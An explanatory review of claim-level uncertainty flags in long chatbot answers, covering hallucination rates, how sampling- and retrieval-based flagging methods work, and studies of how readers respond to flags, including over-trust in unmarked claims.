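# Claim-level uncertainty flags in long chatbot answers and their effect on readers

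## What claim-level flags are and how their effect on readers is measured

A claim-level uncertainty flag is a visible mark on one statement in a chatbot's answer, showing that the statement may be false. The mark can be a coloured background, an underline, a symbol or a number. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, and their longer answers can contain dozens of statements. Some interfaces split such an answer into claims, which are statements that can each be true or false on their own. A flagging method then scores each claim and selects which ones to mark. The score usually comes from asking the model again and comparing its answers, or from comparing the claim with documents.

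Many chat windows also carry a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. Unlike a claim-level flag, the notice applies equally to every sentence, so it gives a reader no reason to check one sentence before another. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026), a review of how people treat AI advice, found weak and mixed evidence for such general warnings. In one trial it covers, a notice did not change how medical students responded to a chatbot's diagnostic advice.

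Here is an invented answer about the Eiffel Tower, without flags:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair in Paris. Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of it himself. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, when the Empire State Building passed it. Workers repaint it about every seven years.

And the same answer with flags, where bold type stands for the highlight:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair in Paris. Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of it himself. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930, **when the Empire State Building passed it**. **Workers repaint it about every seven years.**

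Two of these claims are false. In fact, the Chrysler Building passed the tower in 1930, and Maurice Koechlin, an engineer in Eiffel's firm, drew the first sketch. The flagging method marked the first false claim and a true claim about paint, but missed the second false claim. The claim about the sketch is an unmarked claim, meaning one without a flag in an answer where other claims have flags. A reader who sees two highlights may well assume that everything else has passed a check. So besides asking whether flags help people catch false claims, one has to ask whether they lead people to trust the unmarked claims too much, and whether a reader can still judge the answer as a whole.

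### Why one answer mixes true and false claims

Some facts appear thousands of times in a language model's training data, and others appear once or never. A long answer requires many names, dates and figures, and the model's guesses appear in the same confident tone as the well-known facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes hallucination partly to leaderboards that rank models by accuracy alone, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. It compares two 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model therefore ranks higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. *IUQ* (2026) found that models were more likely to combine faithful and fabricated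 claims in a single response on the topics of FActScore, a test built on biographies, than on those of the broader LongFact.

Hallucinations look rarer when counted by claim than by answer. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 setups of current AI agents, which are models working with tools such as search and calculation, on 230 finance questions taken from real requests. Depending on the setup, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest share of affected answers, at 0.9%. The setup that ranked fourth on overall quality, built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had at least one hallucinated claim in 41.7% of its answers. Averaged over the 18 setups, the share of affected answers rose from 12.2% on the simplest requests to 19.6% on the most complex.

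For these figures, Zhou and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's record of retrieved material supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. The full rate of false claims is probably higher, because this definition excludes wrong numbers copied from a bad source and claims they could not settle with the available evidence.

Other audits from 2026 also found higher error rates per answer than per claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. On questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, one system built on the small model Llama 3 8B hallucinated in 9.5% of its claims and 48.3% of its answers. The best system, built on GPT-5, still hallucinated in 20.1% of its answers to those questions and 8.3% of its answers to another set. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two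 reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports for venture capital investors. They found 84.2% of the claims fully supported, but 14 of the 20 reports needed a correction. Six of the 29 corrections added an important point that the report had left out, which a claim-level flag could not have marked.

A flagging method also has to handle a third kind of claim, one that outside evidence can neither confirm nor refute. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), an audit of 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles written by a model, confirmed 94% of claims near its starting subjects but only 56% on the most remote ones. The share shown to be false stayed under 2% throughout, while the share that could not be settled either way grew.

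The rate of factual errors in everyday chat is hard to estimate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test used conversations in which users had reported errors, and OpenAI expects error rates in those to be much higher than in ordinary use.

### A worked example: 20 claims, 4 of them false

Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 16 true and 4 false. The flagging method marks 3 of the false claims and 2 of the true ones. Its hit rate, the share of false claims it marks, is 3 in 4, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims it marks, is 2 in 16, or 12.5%.

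The reader sees five flagged claims and fifteen unmarked ones, but not the share of each group that is false. Three of the five flagged claims are false (60%), compared with one of the fifteen unmarked claims (a little under 7%).

A reader who knows only that a fifth of the claims are false should be 80% confident in each one. With flags, the reader should be 40% confident in a flagged claim and about 93% confident in an unmarked one, so it is reasonable to trust unmarked claims more than before. The reader over-trusts them if, for instance, they treat unmarked claims as certain, or skip checking a drug dose, where a 1-in-15 chance of error matters a great deal.

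This makes over-trust harder to measure. An experiment might show that readers accept an unmarked false claim more often when other claims carry flags than when the answer has no flags. This is a real harm, but a perfectly informed reader would also accept unmarked claims more readily when others are flagged. To show over-trust, a study has to compare readers' confidence in unmarked claims with how often such claims are true.

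If the model improves so that only 1 claim in 20 is false and the flagging method stays the same, the method flags an average of 0.75 false claims per answer (75% of 1) and 2.375 true ones (12.5% of 19). Of the flagged claims, 0.75 out of 3.125 are false, or 24%, so about three in four flags are now on true claims even though the method's error rates haven't changed. Of the unflagged claims, 0.25 out of 16.875 are false, or about 1.5%.

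The general rule is easiest to state in odds, the ratio of false claims to true ones. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 75 / 12.5 = 6. The absence of a flag multiplies them by the share of false claims the method misses divided by the share of true claims it leaves unflagged, here 25 / 87.5 = 2/7. The method determines both multipliers, and the base rate, the share of claims that were false to begin with, determines the starting odds.

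| Claims false before flagging | Flagged claims that are false | Unmarked claims that are false | Flagged claims to check per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 6.7% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 24% | 1.5% | 4.2 |
| 2% | 11% | 0.6% | 9.2 |

The base rate also affects how a reader should use flags. In the first answer, a reader who disbelieves every flagged claim and believes the rest judges 17 of 20 claims correctly, compared with 16 for a reader who believes everything. If only one of the 20 claims were false, the first reader would judge about 17.4 correctly on average, and the second would judge 19 correctly. With these hit and false-alarm rates, and if all mistakes count equally, disbelieving flagged claims is worse than believing everything once fewer than 1 claim in 7 is false. Below that rate, flags are useful only for choosing which claims to check. At a 5% base rate, a reader who checks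 flagged claims needs about four checks to find each error, compared with 20 for a reader who checks claims at random.

The low rows of the table are probably closer to current models, judging by the claim-level rates above. The example assumes that the hit rate stays the same as models improve, but it may fall, since the remaining errors could be the hardest to catch. Zhou and colleagues give a real case of the false-alarm problem. If they had marked every claim without support in the agent's record as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of those marks, depending on the setup, would have been on claims that outside evidence confirms.

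### What the studies count

An experiment on flags usually uses answers in which the researchers already know which claims are true. Some participants see flags and others don't, and the researchers record which claims each group accepts, rejects or looks up. Participants can err by accepting false output (over-reliance) or rejecting true output (under-reliance). Verification here means checking a claim outside the answer, for example by searching or opening a source. Six outcomes recur in the studies, and the 20-claim answer shows how they differ.

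| Outcome | What the researchers count | In the 20-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of flagged errors | False claims with a flag that readers reject | 3 claims |
| Detection of unmarked errors | False claims without a flag that readers reject | 1 claim |
| Rejection of true claims | True claims that readers reject | 16 claims, 2 of them flagged |
| Verification | Claims that readers check elsewhere, and whether the check gives the right result | Any of the 20 |
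| Final accuracy | Correct judgements or decisions at the end | All 20 |
| Stated trust | Ratings on a questionnaire | No particular claim |

A very suspicious reader might reject all five flagged claims and seven of the unmarked ones, including the false one. This reader catches every error and scores perfectly on the first two outcomes, but also rejects eight true claims. Final accuracy is 12 out of 20, worse than if the reader had believed everything. A second reader looks up the five flagged claims, gets the right result each time and accepts the rest. That reader misses the one unmarked error and scores 19 out of 20. A study that counted only detected errors would rank the first reader above the second.

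When most claims in an answer are true, readers can score well on final accuracy by accepting all of them, and a flag that helps with a rare serious error barely changes the score. Final accuracy also doesn't show whether a reader correctly rejected a claim because of a search, prior knowledge or a hunch.

### Why stated trust cannot stand in for the rest

Blanchard and colleagues find most of the gaps in the process between seeing a cue and making a decision. They separate skepticism, verification and reliance, which studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against other sources, and they distinguish attempted from successful verification because a person can look something up and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the response affects the decision. A person can be skeptical of an answer and still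 rely on it, perhaps because checking takes too long, or can reject an answer without having found anything wrong with it.

All 18 studies in the review's table examine reliance, but six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. When reliance changes after a cue, how the cue led to that change is therefore mostly guesswork. This matters for flags because a flag shows readers where to look but gives them no evidence. Flags could plausibly lead readers to attempt more checks without making any one check more likely to succeed, and a study that records only the final decision would not detect this. The review's evidence is also mostly indirect where flags are concerned. It covers warnings, citations, explanations and hedged wording, and only three of the 18 studies list highlighting among the cues they tested.

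Most studies include a questionnaire, but people's answers can change independently of what they do. The clearest example is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant whose responses the researchers had written in advance. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without clickable sources, in every combination. Explanations and sources both raised participants' confidence in their own answers and their ratings of how well the response justified itself. But explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. The confidence ratings alone would not have revealed that explanations made people more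 likely to accept errors.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that the review describes, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements that an AI had written. In another, by Bo and colleagues, 400 people worked on logic and estimation problems with help from a language model. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and a less direct style of answer each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings. But in general none of them made people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after deciding poorly when to rely on the model.

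Flags also make a single trust rating harder to interpret, because it is unclear what the reader is rating. A flag might lower a reader's trust in the marked claim, raise trust in the unmarked ones, and improve the reader's opinion of the product because it discloses uncertainty. A seven-point rating of the assistant combines these effects, so it could stay the same even if all three occurred. Ratings are still useful, since a product that nobody trusts goes unused, but they do not measure whether readers reject the right claims.

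### What people do in ordinary conversations

Experiments ask people to judge answers, but in ordinary use nobody asks them to. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, November 2026) gives some idea of how people respond in ordinary use. The study examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a set of publicly shared conversations, and WildChat, a set of conversations collected with users' consent. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into three groups: accepting (carrying on with no visible objection), checking (asking for evidence or confirmation) and challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction). Checking and challenging, which Biswas and Lin together call scrutiny, made up 28.7% of these replies.

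This does not measure the share of people who verify. The records contain no clicks or outside searches, so a user who looked the claim up, found it correct and moved on counts as accepting. A user who types "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although asking the same system that produced the claim is not verification in the sense used here. Users who left without replying are not counted. In a sample, one human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels, but nobody has measured how many cases the model missed.

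Within those limits, the study suggests that expressions of doubt have little effect. After an answer with hedged wording, the probability of checking relative to accepting was 10% higher than after other answers, and the probability of challenging relative to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedging was associated with slightly more checking and with less challenging. These results can't predict the effect of flags, because they are correlations and because a hedge in a sentence is a vaguer cue than a highlight on a particular claim. They are still a reason not to expect an expression of doubt alone to lead many people to check.

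Scrutiny also varies widely between conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or more. Of the conversations that opened with a technical problem, 14.0% were in that top tenth, compared with 5.2% of those that opened with a writing task. Paying people to judge claims in an experiment probably makes them all behave more like users with a technical problem, so the results may not apply to people who want a draft finished.

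Chatbot answers often give little help to readers who do want to verify a claim. Biswas and Lin found wording that appeals to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers and a web address in 1.33%. Their detector over-counts such appeals, and correcting for this lowers the ratio of appeals to web addresses from about 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. In most of these conversations, a reader who saw a flag would have had to find a source without help.

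## Flags from sampling: asking the model again and comparing the answers

The simplest way to compute flags uses no outside source. A program sends the user's request to the same model several more times and compares the new answers with the one on the screen. The answers differ because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A fact that appeared many times in the training data tends to stay the same across answers, while a guessed date tends to change. Sampling agreement is the degree to which the new answers support a claim in the original one.

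The program splits the answer into claims and samples further answers. It then tests whether each new answer supports each claim, averages the results into a score for each claim, and flags any claim that scores below a chosen threshold.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into claims, one sentence at a time. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) require that the claims follow from the text, cover everything in it that someone could check, and each keep their meaning when read alone.

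It is hard to preserve a sentence's meaning when splitting it into claims. In one example, a sentence reports that John Smith argued for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" omits that context. A fact-checking system might find that Smith opposes regulating AI and judge the claim false, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence.

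Splitting also has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but further splitting could produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson leave finer splitting out of their requirements, and cite earlier work in which it did not consistently improve fact-checking.

Some sentences are ambiguous. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson built, sets a sentence aside when neither the question nor the surrounding text makes its meaning clear. It set aside at most 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model doing the splitting. This makes sense in a fact-checking system, but in an interface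 with flags, these sentences would be unmarked and look the same as ones that had passed. Any claims the splitter overlooks would also be unmarked, so some unmarked claims may never have been scored.

### Scoring a claim by the answers that support it

The plainest scoring rule is claim-response entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Small language models trained for this task, called natural language inference models, take two texts and estimate the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, write the score as an average of such probabilities:

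> score(s) = (1/m) × [P(y₁ entails s) + P(y₂ entails s) + … + P(yₘ entails s)]

Here, s is the claim, and y₁ to yₘ are the m further answers. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the program flags s if the score is below the threshold.

Suppose the program samples ten more answers to check the claim, from the Eiffel Tower answer, that workers repaint the tower about every seven years. Six give the same interval, and the inference model puts the probability of entailment at 0.95 for each. One gives an interval of ten years and gets 0.02. Three don't mention paint and get 0.05 each. The probabilities add up to 5.87, so the score, which is their average, is about 0.59. The program would flag this true claim at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.5.

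The difference comes from the three answers that don't mention painting. Six of the other seven agree, so leaving those three out would give 0.86. Whether to count omissions against a claim is a design choice. Fabricated details often appear in only one answer and aren't contradicted by the others, so ignoring omissions would let many through. But minor true details are also missing from most answers. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) measured how often further answers supported true and false claims in biographies written by two early OpenAI models, using 20 further answers for each biography. On average, 56% of InstructGPT's further answers supported a true claim and 16% supported a false one. For ChatGPT the figures were 63% and 28%. False claims mostly had low scores, but the scores of true claims were spread over the whole range, so flagging low scores produces many false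 alarms.

An alternative that takes less computation than sampling is to use the probability the model assigned to each word as it produced the answer, but this probability also falls when a fact has two common phrasings, such as "footballer" and "football player".

### Semantic entropy

An older and better-known method measures how much the answers disagree with one another. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to longer text. The program samples several answers to one question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" land in the same group when the question asks for the capital of France. The program then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure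 of spread:

> entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. This is the simplified version, which counts answers. The full version weights them by the probabilities that the model assigned to them.

Suppose the question is who drew the first sketch of the Eiffel Tower, and six of ten answers name Maurice Koechlin, three name Gustave Eiffel and one names the architect Stephen Sauvestre. The entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If all ten answers name the same person, the only group has a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. If all ten name different people, the entropy is at its maximum of about 2.30.

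Comparing long answers takes extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model split a biography into claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. The original model then answered each question three times, seeing only the part of the biography before the claim. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the result over the six questions.

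A claim can have low entropy and still get a low entailment score. If nine of ten answers name Koechlin and the tenth is the original claim that Eiffel drew the sketch, the entropy is only about 0.33, well below the 0.90 of the first example. The entailment score would be near 0, since all nine further answers contradict the claim. Entropy measures how much the answers vary, so it is the same whether the claim on the reader's screen matches the majority or is the odd one out.

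Farquhar and colleagues tested short answers from models of the time, such as Llama 2, and found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than entropy computed on the exact wording. For long text, they used GPT-4 biographies of 21 people with little written about them online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true. The main source of errors was the question-writing step, because the questions sometimes did not address the point of the claim.

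### How well the methods separate true claims from false ones

Earlier papers had compared a few of these methods at a time. In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues tested a wide range of them together. They grouped the methods by three choices: whether to split the answer into sentences or claims, how to score each piece, and how to combine the scores into one for the whole answer.

The study used five models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, and wrote ten further samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded every claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. Depending on the model and the dataset, 65% to 79% of claims were true.

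The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC across the five models for the best version of each method. The last column uses the study's formulas to calculate how many extra texts a language model has to write for a typical answer of 25 claims.

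| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra texts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Claims, graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | about 31 |
| Claims, questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |
| Sentences, entailment | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 | 10 |

The graph method collects every claim from every sample, links each claim to the samples that support it, and scores a claim by how central it is in the network. It gains almost nothing over plain entailment, which was never more than 0.01 behind the best method in any of the ten combinations of model and dataset. In all ten, plain entailment also beat two variants that penalize a claim less when a sample doesn't mention it. So counting omissions against a claim seems to be worth the false alarms, at least for ranking claims. Five samples were usually enough, since accuracy barely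 improved beyond that.

Flagging claims gave better results throughout than flagging sentences. Sentences in these answers held about five claims on average, and only 35% to 58% of sentences counted as correct. An interface that marked every faulty sentence would mark about half the answer, without showing which part of each sentence was wrong.

Question-based methods, including semantic entropy, did worst on claims, and Bouchard and colleagues give a convincing reason. Take the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because Ryan is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so different answers don't indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer, but the question reveals it. A sentence listing all of Ryan's professions would turn into a good question, and the question-based methods did do better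 on sentences in most cases. The result is weaker evidence against the 2024 method than the table suggests, because Farquhar and colleagues worked with larger claims and asked six questions about each, while the comparison asked one.

None of the scores works well as a probability. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a method's scores and the share of claims that turn out true, was rarely below 0.1. An interface that printed a score of 0.7 as "70% likely to be true" would often mislead readers. The scores are more useful for ranking claims, but the threshold for flagging a claim has to come from a test on similar answers.

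In the same study, Bouchard and colleagues deleted the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, which raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. This implies that about 46% of the deleted claims were false, compared with 10% of those kept. If an interface had flagged the lower-scoring half instead of deleting it, a flag would have roughly doubled the odds that a claim was false, compared with a factor of six in the invented 20-claim example. With a model that gets only 2% of its claims wrong, the same hit and false-alarm rates would flag more than a third of the claims, and about 96% of the flagged claims would be true. A product would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more errors.

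In the same study, the average entailment score of an answer's claims was a fair guide to the share of them that were true. On the biographies, the correlation was 0.56 to 0.73, depending on the model. On science and geography, the best method for each model reached only 0.37 to 0.62. Using the lowest score instead of the average, which is roughly what a reader does when one flag makes them dismiss the whole answer, lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

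### Reading uncertainty from inside the model

Even the method here that needs the least computation makes the model write the answer several times. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), published in July by researchers at Amazon and Northeastern University, needs this repeated sampling only during training. It uses a probe, a small network of about 25 million parameters, to read the language model's hidden states, which are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each word on the way to predicting the next. The probe leaves the language model unchanged.

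To train the probe, the researchers collected one main answer and 20 further samples for each of 20,000 prompts. A second language model split the main answer into claims and judged whether each sample supported the claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The label for a claim is the number of contradicting samples divided by the number that took either side, so here silence doesn't count. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden states of the main answer alone, and to find the stretch of text, or span, that each claim occupies. In the researchers' illustration, a sentence says that Marie Curie, a Polish physicist, won the Nobel Prize in 1901. "Polish physicist" gets an uncertainty of 0.08 and "1901" gets 0.81. (The prize came in 1903.)

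Once trained, the probe adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to answer. Across five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, it reached an AUROC of 0.908 to 0.944. These figures are not comparable with the much lower ones in the table above, because they measure how well the probe predicts what 20 samples would have said. A perfect score would only make it as good as the samples. The paper's comparison with sampling methods also favors the probe. The strongest sampling method reached 0.808 on the main test model, Qwen3-14B, but the researchers had it score the whole answer and applied that score to every span. They did not test claim-by-claim entailment.

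The better evidence comes from five human annotators, who checked 2,000 randomly chosen spans from Qwen3-14B's answers and had to cite an outside source for every verdict. They found 18.6% of the spans false. When the fifth of spans that the probe rated most uncertain was removed, 10.5% of the rest were false. This implies that about half of the removed spans were false and that they included about 55% of all the errors. Flagging those spans would therefore be quite useful, although nearly half of the errors would stay unmarked.

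The probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to outsiders, so in practice only the company running a model can add it. Each model needs its own probe, and building the training data takes about 40 hours of GPU time and $1,000 of judging. Zhang and colleagues tested the probe only on English factual text.

### False claims that every sample repeats

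Suppose all ten further answers had said that Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch. The entailment score would be close to 1 and the entropy would be 0. The false claim would score about as well as the tower's opening date and go unflagged. No threshold would fix this, because one strict enough to flag a unanimous claim would flag every claim.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a different random draw would give a different answer. They explicitly excluded errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them.

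The annotators' verdicts in Zhang and colleagues give the best estimate of how common the consistent errors are. The table sorts the 2,000 spans by their label, which is the share of samples that contradicted the span among those that either supported or contradicted it. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Samples that contradict the claim | Spans | Spans that are false | Share of all false spans |
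|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,562 | 5.8% | 24% |
| 20% to 40% | 122 | 36.1% | 12% |
| 40% to 60% | 66 | 47.0% | 8% |
| 60% to 80% | 81 | 72.8% | 16% |
| 80% or more | 169 | 87.6% | 40% |

The share of false spans rises at every step, so sampling agreement clearly helps identify them. But about a quarter of all false spans are in the top row, where the samples almost never contradict them. With a threshold at 50%, only 8.6% of the spans below it are false, but there are so many spans in that group that it contains about 147 of the 373 false ones, or 39%. Zhang and colleagues describe these as cases where the model repeats the same error in every sample. That is a little too strong, since a label below 50% only requires a majority of the samples.

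Of the spans above the threshold, 22.3% are true, so their flags are false alarms. The researchers examined 45 of these false alarms and found that in 40 the samples really did contradict one another. The model had been inconsistent about a fact it happened to get right in the main answer, so better splitting or judging would not have removed those flags.

To see what the repeated errors were about, Cheng and colleagues took the claims labelled false in their biographies and checked by hand the tenth with the highest agreement. More than half were true claims that the benchmark had labelled wrongly, which suggests that sampling methods may do somewhat better than tests on such benchmarks indicate. That left 91 real errors by InstructGPT and 37 by ChatGPT. In 40 of InstructGPT's 91, the model had described the wrong person, for instance a musician instead of a political activist of the same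 name. Other errors were wrong numbers, such as 1977 for the birth year of the actor Chadwick Boseman, who was born in 1976. Some were out of date, like a footballer's former club. In a few cases the model named a better-known place instead of the right one, placing a man from Ripley, Tennessee, in Nashville. A careful reader would want to catch many of these errors but could not detect them from the wording.

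Some evidence suggests the problem grows as models improve. Sampling agreement separated true from false claims less well for ChatGPT than for the older InstructGPT (AUROC 0.764 against 0.856), and ChatGPT repeated its false claims across samples more often. In the 2026 comparison, entailment scores worked less well for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o-mini, and less well for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on both datasets. Some of these gaps are tiny, and three pairs of older models are weak evidence about current ones. But the trend makes sense, because a better model stops guessing about facts it has learned, and its remaining errors include false claims it learned just as firmly.

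Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty even when every sample repeats the same error, so a probe might detect errors that sampling misses. This is possible, but their training labels mark exactly these claims as certain, which pushes the probe towards giving them low uncertainty too. Comparing the answer with samples from a different model, or checking it against outside documents, seems more promising.

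Zhang and colleagues also warn that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. This mistake does the most harm when the model consistently repeats an error. They advise designers to state that a claim with low uncertainty can still be false, and to avoid any visual style that makes unhighlighted text look verified. They did not test this advice on readers. Their figures do justify some extra trust in unhighlighted text. With the threshold at 50%, 8.6% of unhighlighted spans are false, compared with 18.6% of all spans.

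### Showing sampling agreement to readers

Cheng and colleagues built RELIC, a system that shows readers how well the sampled answers agree. Small bars appear above key words in the answer. The blue part of each bar shows how many of the other samples support the word, the orange part shows how many contradict it, and the empty part shows how many don't mention the matter. Clicking on a bar lists the alternatives, such as other birth years, and highlights the sentences they come from. Readers can also edit the text and watch the bars change. Unlike a flag, which marks only the doubtful words, RELIC shows the degree of support for many words.

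The design grew out of sessions in which five people used an ordinary interface to answer questions from generated text. All of them regenerated the answer to compare versions, but never more than five times. One said that comparing more than three was too much, and that they would pick three at random even if given ten. This is a good reason to have a program compare the versions.

Cheng and colleagues then asked ten people to check a biography that InstructGPT had written of Don Featherstone, the creator of the pink plastic lawn flamingo. The participants talked through their decisions, filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. On a seven-point scale, they rated the system 5.7 for ease of use and 5.9 for enjoyment, but only 4.6 for how confident they felt while using it, with wide differences between participants.

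All ten participants treated the number of supporting samples as the most important cue, but, like the scoring methods, they differed on how to treat details that samples omitted. One removed any detail that most samples left out. Another kept such details as long as no sample contradicted them. Some made a doubtful claim vaguer instead of deleting it, changing 2007 to "2000s". Most of the model's samples gave Featherstone's birthplace as Leominster, Massachusetts. One participant noticed that a single sample gave Worcester, which also appeared in the name of a school, and shortened the claim to "Massachusetts". Featherstone was born in Worcester, so the edit removed an error that most of the samples shared.

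Other remarks are less encouraging. One participant felt comfortable when all the orange bars turned blue after an edit, although blue indicates that the samples agree and doesn't prove that the claims are true. The same participant had seen models make errors confidently and also wanted evidence from other sources. Another said that the highlighted text took almost all of their attention and that they had ignored the separate list of claims. This is a single comment, but it describes how readers could miss an error outside the highlights.

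The RELIC study can't show that the system helps people verify text better, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that it does. All ten participants used RELIC, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not count how many false claims each person caught or how many true ones they deleted. Everyone also worked on the same biography after a demonstration, which probably made them more careful than usual. The study does show that people can understand sampling agreement and will act on it. It did not measure over-trust in text without bars, or whether participants could judge how reliable the biography was overall.

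Another early prototype from the same 2024 conference, *HILL* (Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues, 2024), started from what users wanted to see. The team showed nine people three mock-ups of a chat window, with 17 features between them, and asked which helped most. Six put links to sources among their favourites, while only one chose the underlining of uncertain passages. Nobody chose the general disclaimer, and one participant already knew to be careful and found it no help. The team then built a working version on top of ChatGPT that highlights possible hallucinations. They surveyed 17 people about its design, ran it on 128 questions from a standard test set and interviewed five users about how far they relied on it. They report that the highlights made users more cautious, but caution reported in an interview could mean rejecting more false claims, more true ones or both.

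## Flags from retrieval: checking each claim against sources

A retrieval check compares each claim with documents from a web search or the user's files, rather than with further answers from the same model. It can expose a false claim that the model repeats in every sample. It also gives the reader a passage to look at, while a flag from sampling gives only a reason for suspicion. However, it requires a search step, which introduces its own errors.

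### From claim to verdict

Once a program has split an answer into claims, it rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. In the Eiffel Tower answer, "Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of it himself" becomes "Gustave Eiffel drew the first sketch of the Eiffel Tower". The program turns this into search queries, collects passages from the results and has a language model compare them with the claim. The model marks the claim as contradicted if a history credits Maurice Koechlin, supported if a page credits Eiffel, and "not found" if the results only give opening hours and ticket prices. The designer has to decide whether to flag only contradicted claims or the "not found" ones as well.

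The procedure comes from tools for grading language models. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2023, splits a model-written biography into short facts, compares each one with Wikipedia and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. In their tests, the automated score came within 2 percentage points of the score from human checkers. This doesn't show that individual flags would be accurate, because errors can cancel out in the total. If a checker passes one false claim and fails one true claim, the score is still correct, but flags would show readers both wrong verdicts.

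SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model writes a query, reads the results, writes another query, and after several rounds decides whether the results support the claim. On about 16,000 claims that people had already checked, SAFE matched the human verdict 72% of the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE and the human checkers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time, though any shared mistakes would lower that figure. Both tools label a relevant claim either "supported" or "not supported", so neither distinguishes a contradicted claim from one that the search could not settle.

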